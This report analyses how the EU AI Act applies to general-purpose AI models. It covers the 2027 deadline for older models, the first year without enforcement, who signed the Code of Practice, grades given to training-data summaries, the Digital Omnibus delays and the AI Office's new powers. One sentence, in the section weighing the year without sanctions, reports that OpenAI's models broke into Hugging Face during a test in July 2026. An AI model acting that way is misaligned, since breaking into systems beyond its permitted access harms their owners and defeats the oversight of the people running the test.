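A model released in July 2025 will be two years old at the deadline, which is old for a model available only through its developer's own service. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it, and Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, a year after its release. Developers also release replacements quickly. OpenAI placed GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the EU market within nine months, according to the dates in its training summaries, each as a separate model with its own lifecycle.

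At this pace, most of the best-known commercial models from before the cut-off will probably be off the market by August 2027. The exceptions are likely to be models that business customers have built into products and are slow to replace. If a developer retires one version of a model but keeps selling another from the same pre-training run, the model is still on the market and its provider must still comply.

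The Act does not state whether a provider must complete the paperwork for a model it has fully withdrawn before the deadline. The Commission describes a model's lifecycle as covering its development, availability and use. If the provider has switched off the only copies, all of these have ended, and the Commission would have little reason to pursue the matter. Rightsholders might disagree, because they may still want to know whether the provider used their work.

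Withdrawing a model has much less effect when its weights are available for download, because thousands of people may have copies they can keep using. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is probably the clearest example. Meta reported that it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly four times the threshold for presumed systemic risk, so the exemptions for open-source models do not apply. Meta's licence would probably not qualify for them anyway, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain separate permission, and the Commission treats limits based on the number of users as disqualifying.

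Unless Meta successfully contests the classification, it will therefore have to meet the full set of safety duties for this model from August 2027. Some of these duties make little sense for a model whose weights have been public for three years, because Meta cannot protect the weights from theft or add safeguards to copies that other people run. It can still evaluate the model, assess its risks, collect incident reports and warn users. It can also argue that a model from 2024 is no longer among the most advanced, and this argument may well succeed because the Commission compares models with the state of the art at the time of notification.

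Most older downloadable models are much smaller. Providers of those with a genuinely free licence need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data by 2027. Many of the models come from universities, start-ups and informal groups, some of which may no longer exist or may not know that the rules apply to them. The deadline will therefore probably affect fewer of the leading companies' products than its inclusion in the Act suggests, and many small models whose providers the Commission is unlikely to prioritise.

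### Whether the Commission can act before the deadline

Before August 2027, the Commission cannot fine the provider of an older model for lacking a training summary or documentation, because the provider is not required to have them until then.

It is less clear whether the Commission can use its investigative powers on older models in the meantime. The articles that create these powers have applied since August 2026 and make no exception for older models. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, separately from any question of the provider's compliance. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns, Article 93 allows the Commission to request that the provider reduce the risk or even withdraw the model. On this reading, Article 111(3) gives providers more time to prepare their documents and procedures, but does not prevent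 the Commission from responding to a dangerous model.

A provider could reply that Article 111(3) refers to "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" without limiting them to Chapter V. On that reading, the duty to answer an information request or give access to a model would also begin in August 2027. No court has decided the point. The provider's argument is stronger for a request about ordinary documentation than for an evaluation of a serious risk, because demanding ordinary documentation in 2026 would largely defeat the purpose of the extra year. A serious risk is also more likely to come from an older model that the provider is still developing than from one that has not changed since 2025.

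The Commission does not need to settle this question to learn about older models. It can ask providers to share information voluntarily, and the large companies already depend on its goodwill for their newer models. Other laws, including copyright and data protection law, still apply. The Act's rules for products built on an older model also apply, such as the watermarking requirement, which has a separate transition period for existing systems.

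### The incentive to keep extending old models

Under the lifecycle rule, a company with a good pre-training run from early 2025 can keep improving the resulting model for two years without publishing a training summary or meeting the safety duties, while a competitor that starts a new run must comply from the day of release. This matters more the more developers can gain from fine-tuning an existing model. The rule could also favour established companies over newcomers that had no models on the market before the cut-off.

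The advantage is temporary, however, because in August 2027 the provider must document the model's whole lifecycle, including all updates. Delaying a training summary saves little money, and a leading developer is unlikely to put off a better model to avoid writing one. The safety duties are more expensive, but the largest companies need the same procedures for their new models anyway. OpenAI presented GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as new models, with summaries due at once, which suggests that the incentive is weak for leading developers.

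A stricter rule would also have created more work, because the Commission would have had to decide whether each update was a new model, and providers would have had to measure the compute behind every version. But the Commission already asks other companies to make this calculation when they modify a model, and the original provider can do it much more easily because it knows how much compute it used. The draft threshold of one-third would have exempted minor updates and covered the most important cases.

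The more serious problem with the final rule is probably its lack of transparency. A provider does not have to announce that it regards a 2026 release as an older model, or explain why. Rightsholders, customers and researchers therefore cannot tell whether a missing summary is a breach or a lawful delay, as the examples of Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 show. The Commission could fix this without changing the deadline by asking providers to publish the date each model's lifecycle began. It has promised to review the guidelines based on experience, but with eight months left before the deadline, a change made after a long consultation would come too late to be of much use.

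## The first year, when obligations applied without enforcement powers

Providers had little time to prepare for the obligations that began on 2 August 2025, because the main documents explaining them appeared only in the preceding four weeks. The Code of Practice, due on 2 May, came out on 10 July (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*), and the Commission issued its guidelines on 18 July. The template for the compulsory summary of training data followed on 24 July, according to *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a blog post by the law firm WilmerHale. Companies then had nine days to summarise data that some of them had been collecting for years.

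Euronews (2025) reported on the day the Code appeared that it had run into delays and heavy criticism. Complaints from technology companies, publishers and rightsholders included that it would restrict innovation and that it violated EU copyright law. The guidelines were late because the Commission did not open its public consultation on them until 22 April 2025, little more than three months before the rules applied.

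According to the European Commission's signatory page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives) have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. They confirmed this on 1 August, one day before the obligations applied. The Commission had asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, so the earliest to sign did so without knowing for certain that the Code would be accepted.

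Companies had some warning, because the Act had been public since July 2024 and a provider could start on its technical documentation or copyright policy without a Code. But a developer with a fairly small model could not be sure until 18 July 2025 whether the Commission would regard the model as general-purpose, and nobody outside the Commission knew the final format of the training summary until 24 July.

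### What the AI Office offered providers

In its guidelines, the European Commission promised that the AI Office would take a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach". The Office encouraged developers to cooperate with it informally while training a model, so that compliance problems would not delay the release. It expected providers of models with systemic risk to report to it on their own initiative, whether or not they had signed the Code, and to keep cooperating if it later opened formal proceedings. The Commission did not limit this approach to the first year.

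The Commission also recognised in the guidelines that providers of new models might need time to adapt their procedures in the months after August 2025. It asked any company that foresaw difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when it would comply. A company that had never released a model with systemic risk would get "particular consideration", mainly so that it could release its model on time. This partly offsets the advantage that established companies have from the later deadline for older models.

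Few outside organisations could test an advanced model for dangerous capabilities, and the Commission thought their methods might be inconsistent at first. It also said it would take this into account during enforcement, which suggests that its leniency on this point could last beyond August 2026.

The duties remained in force, including the notification due by 16 August 2025. The Commission stated that from 2 August 2026 it would use fines against any provider that was not fully compliant on that day. Whether it can also fine a provider for a breach that had ended by then is a separate question.

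### The promise to signatories

Companies that signed the Code received a more definite assurance. The European Commission said in its questions and answers on the Code that if signatories did not implement every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith. It would not consider them to have broken the Code and would not "reproach them for violating the AI Act".

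The last part is unusual, because it covers the law as well as the voluntary Code. The Commission was more cautious in its separate FAQ on signing, where it said only that the Office "will not necessarily consider them to have broken their commitments" and did not mention violations of the Act. It gave the example of the Code's cybersecurity measures, which a company could hardly put in place within three weeks of publication. Neither page is legally binding, but a signatory that relied on the stronger version could still argue that EU law protects expectations created by an authority's clear assurance. That argument would be weaker if the company had made no effort to comply.

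The assurance covered commitments in the Code and probably did not extend to the training summary. The Code's transparency chapter provides a form for documenting the model, and its copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. The summary has its own template, which the Commission published separately and which all providers must use. The assurance was therefore probably not meant for a signatory that published no summary, since the summary was not a Code measure that needed time to implement.

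Non-signatories did not receive the good-faith promise. They could ask the AI Office for help like any other provider, but they had to report to it on the measures they had taken. The Commission warned that they might face more requests for information, but this warning had little force in the first year because the Commission could not yet compel anyone to answer. The good-faith promise was the main difference in treatment, and a company confident of complying by August 2026 lost little by not having it.

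### Who signed, and who did not

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral AI and the German start-up Aleph Alpha. An early version of the European Commission's published list has 28 names, including Anthropic.

The more recent version of the list has only 21 signatories. Eight little-known organisations, such as Accexible and Lawise, are gone, and one, AI Studio Delta, is new. The Commission does not explain the change on the page. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but the Commission may also have removed organisations that do not develop general-purpose models. All the large companies on the early list are still there.

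Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025) that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported, and according to TechInformed it criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach". The chapter xAI accepted has the heaviest duties, so the company evidently objected to the disclosure and copyright requirements rather than to the amount of work.

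No Chinese company was on the list, according to TechInformed, and none has joined since. This is a larger gap than it may have seemed in 2025, because Chinese companies now publish the strongest downloadable models. The Code covers most leading American and European developers, but the AI Office has to learn about Meta and the Chinese developers in some other way.

Signatories also formed a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help companies apply the Code consistently. The Commission has published the Taskforce's rules of procedure and member list.

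### The technical compliance dialogues

During the year, the AI Office mainly talked to providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a help-desk answer written before the powers began, describes "technical compliance dialogues" about how companies assess and reduce systemic risks. The Office uses them to judge whether a provider complies, answer its questions and get it to improve its practices. The dialogues are not formal proceedings and do not end in a legal decision.

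The Commission called the dialogues a "first tool of choice" and said that the Office would continue and, if anything, intensify them after August 2026, using its formal powers where dialogue was not enough. In the same answer, it said that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it, but gave no figures. It also did not say how many dialogues had taken place, with whom, or what any company had changed as a result.

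The only account from the companies' side comes from Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents non-EU model providers in the EU. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he briefly recalls that supervision before August 2026 was "very cooperative". His clients had an interest in cooperative supervision, so his comment is better evidence of the tone of the exchanges than of their results.

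Companies submitted written reports alongside the dialogues. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a page of practical instructions, tells them to send documents through EU SEND, a secure transfer service. The documents include notifications of models with systemic risk, requests to reassess a model's classification, reports of serious incidents, and the safety documents that the Code requires. Non-signatories use the same service to explain how they intend to comply. The Act requires the Commission to keep this material confidential where it contains trade secrets or bears on public safety. The Commission does not seem to have published even the number of notifications it received.

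### Safety frameworks and model reports

Under the Code's third chapter, a company with a systemic-risk model writes two main documents and sends both to the AI Office. The Safety and Security Framework sets out how the company manages systemic risks in general, and the Model Report applies this to a particular model. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide on the independent website artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that companies have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

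The public does not know which companies filed these documents in the first year, but outsiders could read the safety frameworks that companies published for other reasons. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of research on AI risks. More than half of these frameworks were announced that year. Anthropic and OpenAI had published early versions in 2023, and more companies followed after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, where a number of them voluntarily committed to writing one. The Act may have encouraged some of the later frameworks, but it is hard to say how many would have appeared without it.

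In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, assessed the 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria covering risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. The criteria came from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. But they also found the commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

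Scores against nuclear-industry practice do not measure compliance with the Act. A company could score badly and still satisfy the Code, and the version it sent to the AI Office may contain much more detail than the public one. The result still matters for the value of the closed dialogues, because if outsiders cannot judge a company's safety measures from what it publishes, they depend on the AI Office's judgement, which they cannot check.

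### Training summaries

The training summary is the only obligation that anyone can check, because the Act requires providers to publish it. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper from the AI Accountability Lab and the Mozilla Foundation, is the most thorough study of the first year.

They turned the Commission's template into 242 questions. Some tested whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, for a transparency score. Others tested whether a reader could find and understand it, for a usefulness score. One evaluator marked each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and a second checked the marks. The marks were then averaged, with more weight given to important questions, and converted to grades from A+ to F.

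They then searched the web, model repositories, company legal pages and technical reports for summaries to grade, beginning with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. By January 2026, more than five months after the obligation began, they had found none from those six companies. They had found four from smaller organisations, plus a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the template, though Microsoft did not describe it as following the template.

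A search like this can miss documents, particularly because the Act does not specify where they should appear. But the companies' responses support the finding. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required, and Mistral did not reply.

Three of the four organisations with a summary had not signed the Code. Hugging Face had published one for its small SmolLM3 model, the Swiss AI Initiative for its Apertus models, and SpeakLeash, a Polish open collaboration, for Bielik. The fourth, Bria AI, which makes image models, had signed. The best summary, for Apertus, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Microsoft document scored 33% and 25%.

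The picture had changed by the time enforcement began. On 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab reported that it had found 39 summaries and thought that 20 were missing, not counting models with the 2027 deadline. The average grade was about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The Lab had many complaints about the content:

- Most providers said that they used Common Crawl, but not which of its dated versions, so nobody could work out which pages a model had learned from.
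- No provider named the websites it had scraped itself, although the template asks for the main domains.
- Some, including Mistral, did not identify the crawlers they used, which rightsholders need to know in order to block them.
- Google covered whole families of models in one document, despite large differences in how it had trained them.
- Several companies wrote that they "may" filter illegal content, leaving it unclear whether they had done so for the model in question.

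The Lab also had trouble finding the documents. It found some of the pages by accident, and OpenAI had put its summaries in a help-centre article about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

By December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's tracker listed 80 summaries and 46 models that apparently lacked one. The following table compares the tracker's grades with each provider's position on the Code.

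| Provider | Position on the Code | Summary found by January 2026 | Transparency grade, December 2026 | Usefulness grade, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Not a signatory | Yes | A, B+ | A+ |
| Bria AI | Signed | Yes | B+ | A+ |
| Hugging Face | Not a signatory | Yes | B+ | B+ |
| SpeakLeash | Not a signatory | Yes | B+ | C+ |
| Google | Signed | No | C+ | C |
| xAI | Signed safety chapter only | No | C+, C | C |
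| Mistral | Signed | No | C | C |
| OpenAI | Signed | No | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Signed | No | C+, C | D+ |
| Meta | Refused | No | C | D+ |

Signing the Code made no visible difference to the large companies' summaries. Meta, which refused to sign, has the same grades as most of Anthropic's models, and xAI, which rejected the transparency chapter, does slightly better than OpenAI. Size and openness seem to matter far more. The comparison is partly unfair, because a project that trains on a few public datasets can list them easily, and Bria AI trains only on licensed images, for which the template requires relatively little detail. A company that has collected most of the public web has much more to describe and more reason to fear lawsuits.

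The grades are also not legal findings. The researchers counted the template's optional fields as compulsory, to reward providers that volunteered more information, so a summary could get a C and still comply. Some of the 46 "missing" summaries, such as those for several Claude models, may not be due until August 2027. The absence of any large provider from the January count is harder to explain away.

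### Other evidence on the effect of signing

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, provides a separate check on whether signatories are more open. Of its 39 models from 13 providers, 18 come from four signatories (Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI). The signatories did better on transparency overall, but almost all of their advantage came from documenting how customers may use a model. They were no more open than the other providers about training data or computing costs.

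The benchmark paper suggests that companies selling access through an API need usage policies for their own commercial reasons, while many of the non-signatories were research groups that release models for download. If so, the Code may have had very little effect even where signatories did well. Four companies are too few to settle this, and the Code's documentation form is for authorities and business customers, who may have received information that the public has not.

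Evidence about smaller developers comes from Hugging Face, the platform where most of them publish their models. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a November 2026 study of the platform, found that explicit references to the Act were rare. Developers who did mention the law in a model's description mostly asserted compliance or passed responsibility to whoever used the model next, and seldom explained what they had done. Some wrote that the Act did not apply because theirs was not a general-purpose model, which will often be right, since most models on the platform are small or narrow. The scarcity of references is therefore weak evidence of non-compliance, but it suggests that the rules had not become part of ordinary practice after more than a year.

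### Whether a year without sanctions was worth it

When the Code came out, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that model providers had obtained important concessions in it and had "no excuse not to uphold" it. He also said that the credibility of the EU's rules now depended on real consequences for providers that did not comply, but there were none in the first year.

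Critics who have studied the training summaries think the large companies took advantage of the lack of enforcement. In December 2025, Open Future described the providers as buying time in a "game of chicken", each waiting for another to publish the first full summary. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argued similarly in Tech Policy Press in March 2026 that the companies were presumably exploiting a "legal gray area". That description is generous, because the duty clearly applied, even though it could not yet be enforced.

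The timing of the summaries supports the critics. OpenAI dated its overdue summary for GPT-5.2 a day after the one for GPT-5.5, just before enforcement began. If the difficulty of the work had caused the delay, OpenAI would more likely have published the summaries one at a time, as it finished them. The rise from a handful of summaries in January to 39 in August also reflects new releases and a more experienced search team, but the approach of the first possible fines is the most natural explanation for much of it.

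The collaborative approach has a reasonable defence. The AI Office had no power to compel anyone, so it could either cooperate with companies or do nothing. Companies also needed time to prepare for some of the duties, since they cannot protect their models against sophisticated theft or find a competent outside evaluator within a few weeks of learning what the regulator expects. A developer unsure whether its risk assessment is good enough will probably be franker about the weak points if it does not fear a fine, and the Office needed frank conversations to learn how these companies work.

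The defence is much weaker for the training summary, a form that the Swiss AI Initiative had completed well by January with a small fraction of OpenAI's resources. The Office could have been patient on security and evaluation while issuing an early public reminder about summaries. It needed no enforcement powers to say that a summary was overdue, and a company's failure to publish one is not confidential.

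It is also uncertain how much capacity the Office built. The Commission says it used the year to set up the structures and skills it would need. Just before the powers began, Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed another 38 people for its new enforcement tasks, but only under the 2027 budget, so they would arrive after the preparatory year.

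By comparison, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Office would have had fewer than half that many even if everyone in the two teams worked only on this. The scientific panel had 60 members by the end of July 2026 but had only recently met for the first time, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Two months later, the New York Times found that the Office was still building the technical know-how for enforcement, according to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

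The objection to closed dialogues is harder to answer because the evidence is confidential. The dialogues may have led companies to make important changes to their safety practices, or they may have achieved very little. A serious incident occurred in July 2026, in the last weeks of the first year, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, complained to Soares's publication that Europe's response had been "silence". The Office may well have been in close contact with OpenAI, but it had given outsiders no way to tell.

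There is also reason to doubt that companies keep promises nobody enforces. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments on AI safety inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights from theft. Security is among the areas where the Code gives signatories the most time and outsiders can see the least, so the AI Office should probably have been more sceptical about it than its language about good faith implied.

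The Office could have reduced this problem with little effort by publishing the number of notifications, frameworks and incident reports it had received, and general findings from the dialogues without naming companies. Financial regulators often publish such anonymised findings. Publishing them would also have helped providers that were honestly unsure what the Office wanted.

### Other ways to enforce the rules in the first year

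Someone who believed that a provider was breaking the rules had few alternatives to the AI Office. National authorities had no power over model providers, and companies that build on a model gained the right to lodge a formal complaint only in August 2026. Before then, anyone could write to the AI Office, but it could not open a formal investigation in response.

In theory, someone could probably have sued a model provider in a national court. The Act does not expressly give anyone a right to do so, but EU regulations are directly applicable law that national judges must apply. In 2002 the Court of Justice ruled in *Muñoz*, a dispute between fruit traders over the labelling of grapes, that a trader must be able to sue a competitor in a civil court for breaching the quality rules in an EU regulation. A developer that had published its training summary might have argued by analogy that it could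 sue a rival that had not. German unfair competition law, for example, allows competitors to sue over breaches of rules that regulate market conduct.

The provider would have had good counter-arguments. It could have argued that the Act reserves enforcement to the Commission, and that legislators deliberately postponed sanctions to give companies time, whereas the grape rules had no comparable delay. The claimant would also have needed to show that the duty to publish a summary protects competitors, although its stated purpose is to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. Nobody seems to have brought such a case in the first year, and the outcome would have been hard to predict.

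Consumer organisations could not bring joint claims under the AI Act either. Article 110, which adds the Act to the list of laws that allow such claims across the EU, did not apply until the summer of 2026.

Other laws could still be enforced during this year. An author whose books a company had used could sue under copyright law, and a data protection authority could investigate the use of personal data. But the AI Act's training summary is meant to help people find out whether they have such a claim, and for most of the year the largest developers had not published a summary.

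## The Digital Omnibus and the attempts to delay the Act

Some companies and governments began pressing to postpone the obligations themselves before the first year had started. At a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June 2025, Poland suggested a pause and the Czech Republic called for a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* reported that Commissioner Virkkunen had said she would decide by the end of August whether to pause the Act if standards and guidelines were not ready.

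### The campaign to "stop the clock"

On 3 July 2025, a month before the model obligations began, the heads of nearly 50 European companies published an open letter asking the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission not opening door to generalised "grace period"*. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) put the number at 46. The EU AI Champions Initiative, an industry group, hosts the letter on its website and now lists 58 signatories, a few of them from trade associations.

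The signatories wanted the pause to cover both the rules for high-risk AI systems, due in August 2026, and the rules for general-purpose models, due in August 2025. They objected to the model rules because the Code of Practice had still not appeared. More generally, they objected to "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" regulation, and they wanted the two years for simplifying the rules as well as preparing to follow them.

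Most of the signatories, such as Airbus, Carrefour, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, mainly use AI, so the high-risk rules probably mattered more to them than the model rules. The exceptions include Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models. Mistral signed the Code of Practice within a month of the letter, which suggests it could accept the model rules once it knew what the Commission expected.

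The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", because the Commission had to uphold the legal deadlines. But the refusal was firm only for the August 2025 deadline. Regnier also indicated that the Commission might delay implementing the Code until the end of 2025, and another spokesperson told Euractiv that all options were open for a planned package of changes to the EU's digital laws.

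By July 2025, a pause on the rules for general-purpose AI models was hardly possible. The Commission cannot suspend an EU regulation on its own. It has to propose an amendment, which Parliament and the Council must then adopt. The amendment that eventually postponed the high-risk rules took just over eight months, even though the legislators treated it as urgent. The most the Commission could have offered model providers in July was a promise not to enforce the rules, and it had no enforcement powers until August 2026.

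### From proposal to law

Drafts of the amendment leaked before the Commission published it, and many observers expected a blanket one-year delay. The law firm CMS, which discusses this expectation only for the high-risk rules, noted that the published version instead tied the new dates to the availability of technical standards and guidance.

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 as part of a package that also included changes to data protection law. According to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), the Commission justified the delay by saying that member states had not done enough to implement the Act and that companies needed time to adapt to complex rules.

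White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated the AI part from the rest of the package and fast-tracked it so that the new dates would take effect before the old ones arrived. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* give the dates of the early steps, and the Omnibus itself gives most of the later ones.

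| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposal |
| 13 March 2026 | Council's negotiating position |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament's negotiating position |
| 7 May 2026 | Agreement between the negotiators |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament's final vote |
| 29 June 2026 | Council's final approval |
| 8 July 2026 | Signature |
| 24 July 2026 | Publication |
| 27 July 2026 | Entry into force |
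| 2 August 2026 | Original date for most high-risk rules; start of the Commission's powers over model providers |

The Council of the European Union's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026) dates the agreement to 6 May, while other accounts give 7 May.

The outcome was in doubt for much of the spring. A round of negotiations ended without a deal, and PPC Land's *Brussels AI Act talks collapse but the August 2026 deadline holds* quoted a commentator's warning that there was no delay, "at least for now". Companies with high-risk systems had to choose between paying to comply by August and counting on a delay that had not yet become law.

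Legislators also shortened the wait between publication and entry into force. EU regulations usually enter into force on the twentieth day after publication, which would have been 13 August, eleven days after the high-risk rules were due to begin. The Omnibus entered into force on the third day, six days before the high-risk deadline.

### How the proposal and the final law set the high-risk dates

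The Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. One covers listed uses, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and the other covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for the products.

Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes how the Commission's proposal made the new dates depend on a Commission decision. Once the Commission decided that companies had enough support to comply, such as standards or guidelines, the rules would apply six months later for the listed uses and twelve months later for the products. If it made no such decision, they would apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025),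 a law firm's comparison of the texts, called this a "stop the clock mechanism", echoing the companies' slogan.

If the European standards bodies had finished their work in December 2026 and the Commission had made its decision on 15 January 2027, the rules would have applied to a recruitment tool from 15 July 2027 and to a medical device from 15 January 2028. A decision after early June 2027 would not have changed the date for the recruitment tool, because the latest possible date would have come first.

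The Council of the European Union's working draft of 12 February 2026, the *Second Presidency compromise text*, removed the conditional mechanism and turned its two latest possible dates into fixed ones. Parliament's lead negotiators, Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, also rejected the mechanism because they thought it created too much uncertainty. The final law has the fixed dates.

| Rule | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
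|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk listed uses | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a Commission decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after a Commission decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Watermarking by generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
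| Bans on making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Obligations of model providers | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |
| Commission's powers over model providers, including fines | 2 August 2026 | No change | No change |
| Deadline for older models | 2 August 2027 | No change | No change |

The fixed dates gave companies certainty and possibly some extra time, because the conditional dates could only have been the same or earlier. But the rules will not apply sooner if the standards are ready sooner. If the standards are late again, companies will have the same problem as in 2026, and legislators will face the same pressure to postpone.

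### Smaller changes to the timetable

Article 50(2) requires companies that provide generative AI systems to watermark their output, which means marking AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. The Commission proposed giving systems already on the market six extra months to comply, and the final law gives them four. Systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 must comply from launch.

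The Omnibus also gave member states an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to set up regulatory sandboxes (supervised environments for testing AI systems). Machinery is no longer directly subject to the Act's high-risk requirements. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Articles 102 to 110, which amend other EU laws, now apply from 27 July 2026, six days earlier than planned.

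The Omnibus also moved the cut-off for exempting older high-risk systems, which may matter more in the long run than the new dates. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 can therefore stay exempt indefinitely unless its design changes significantly. Under the original Act, it would have had to comply from its first day on the market.

According to the preamble to the Omnibus, a manufacturer that sells even one unit of a system before the cut-off can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The delay therefore permanently exempts some systems outside the public sector, unless the manufacturer significantly redesigns them.

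### Why the dates for general-purpose models stayed

Legislators did not amend the provisions that set the dates for general-purpose models and their enforcement (Articles 88 to 94, 101, 111(3) and 113(b)). An article on the legal commentary website Mondaq lists the model rules among the requirements that the Omnibus did not delay. The Commission's enforcement powers began on schedule, as Euronews reported that day in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

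The official reasons for the delay hardly apply to models. The preamble cites missing technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up national authorities. Model providers already had the Code of Practice as a substitute for standards, and the Commission, not national authorities, supervises them. The model obligations had also applied since August 2025, so postponing them would have suspended duties that companies already had.

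In a two-page lobbying paper, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, Meta proposed pausing the whole Act, including the rules for general-purpose models, until at least August 2028. *Vereinfachung der Digitalgesetzgebung* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register by Meta's subsidiary Facebook Germany, shows that the subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's digital ministry on 26 March 2026, the day the European Parliament adopted its position.

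Meta argued that a coordinated delay would give companies legal certainty and leave time to review the Act's effect on competitiveness. The delay would also have been very useful to Meta, which had refused to sign the Code and would have gained at least another year for older models such as Llama 3.1 405B.

Meta also wanted regulators, including the AI Office, to have a legal duty to consider innovation when enforcing the Act. Parliament had proposed such a duty for national authorities, but the final law contains none. Meta preferred Parliament's version of the ban on intimate images, which exempted providers with effective safety measures. The final ban has a similar exemption, but Meta's paper may have made no difference, since Parliament already supported the exemption.

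### New powers over chatbots

The Omnibus also changed how the Act is enforced for AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Under the original Act, the AI Office could supervise these systems. The amended Article 75 makes the Office the only authority enforcing the Act for them, and extends its role to systems from other companies in the model provider's corporate group.

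A model developer's own chatbot is the typical case. If a company builds a chatbot on another company's model, the national authorities normally remain responsible for it. They also remain responsible for some systems that would otherwise go to the Office:

- AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices;
- AI for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions;
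- high-risk systems for use in the courts.

The Office supervises the company that provides the system and businesses in the same group that use it. National authorities still supervise a bank or hospital that uses the chatbot. A national authority that suspects the chatbot's provider of breaking the rules can ask the Office to act. The Office must reply within four months, either announcing that it will use its powers or explaining why it will not.

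Articles 75a to 75d set out what the Office can do:

- It can ask for information by simple request, which the company may decline, or by a formal decision, which it may not. A company that gives misleading answers to either risks a fine.
- It can inspect the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It needs a judge's permission where national law requires one, and the police can help if the company resists.
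- It can order the company to give access to the system, explain it and keep relevant data.
- It can accept the company's promises to comply and make them legally binding, and reopen the case if the company breaks them.
- It can fine the company after sending it preliminary findings. The maximum is 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million for banned practices, and 3% or €15 million for most other breaches, generally whichever is higher.
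- It can impose daily penalties until the company cooperates or complies.

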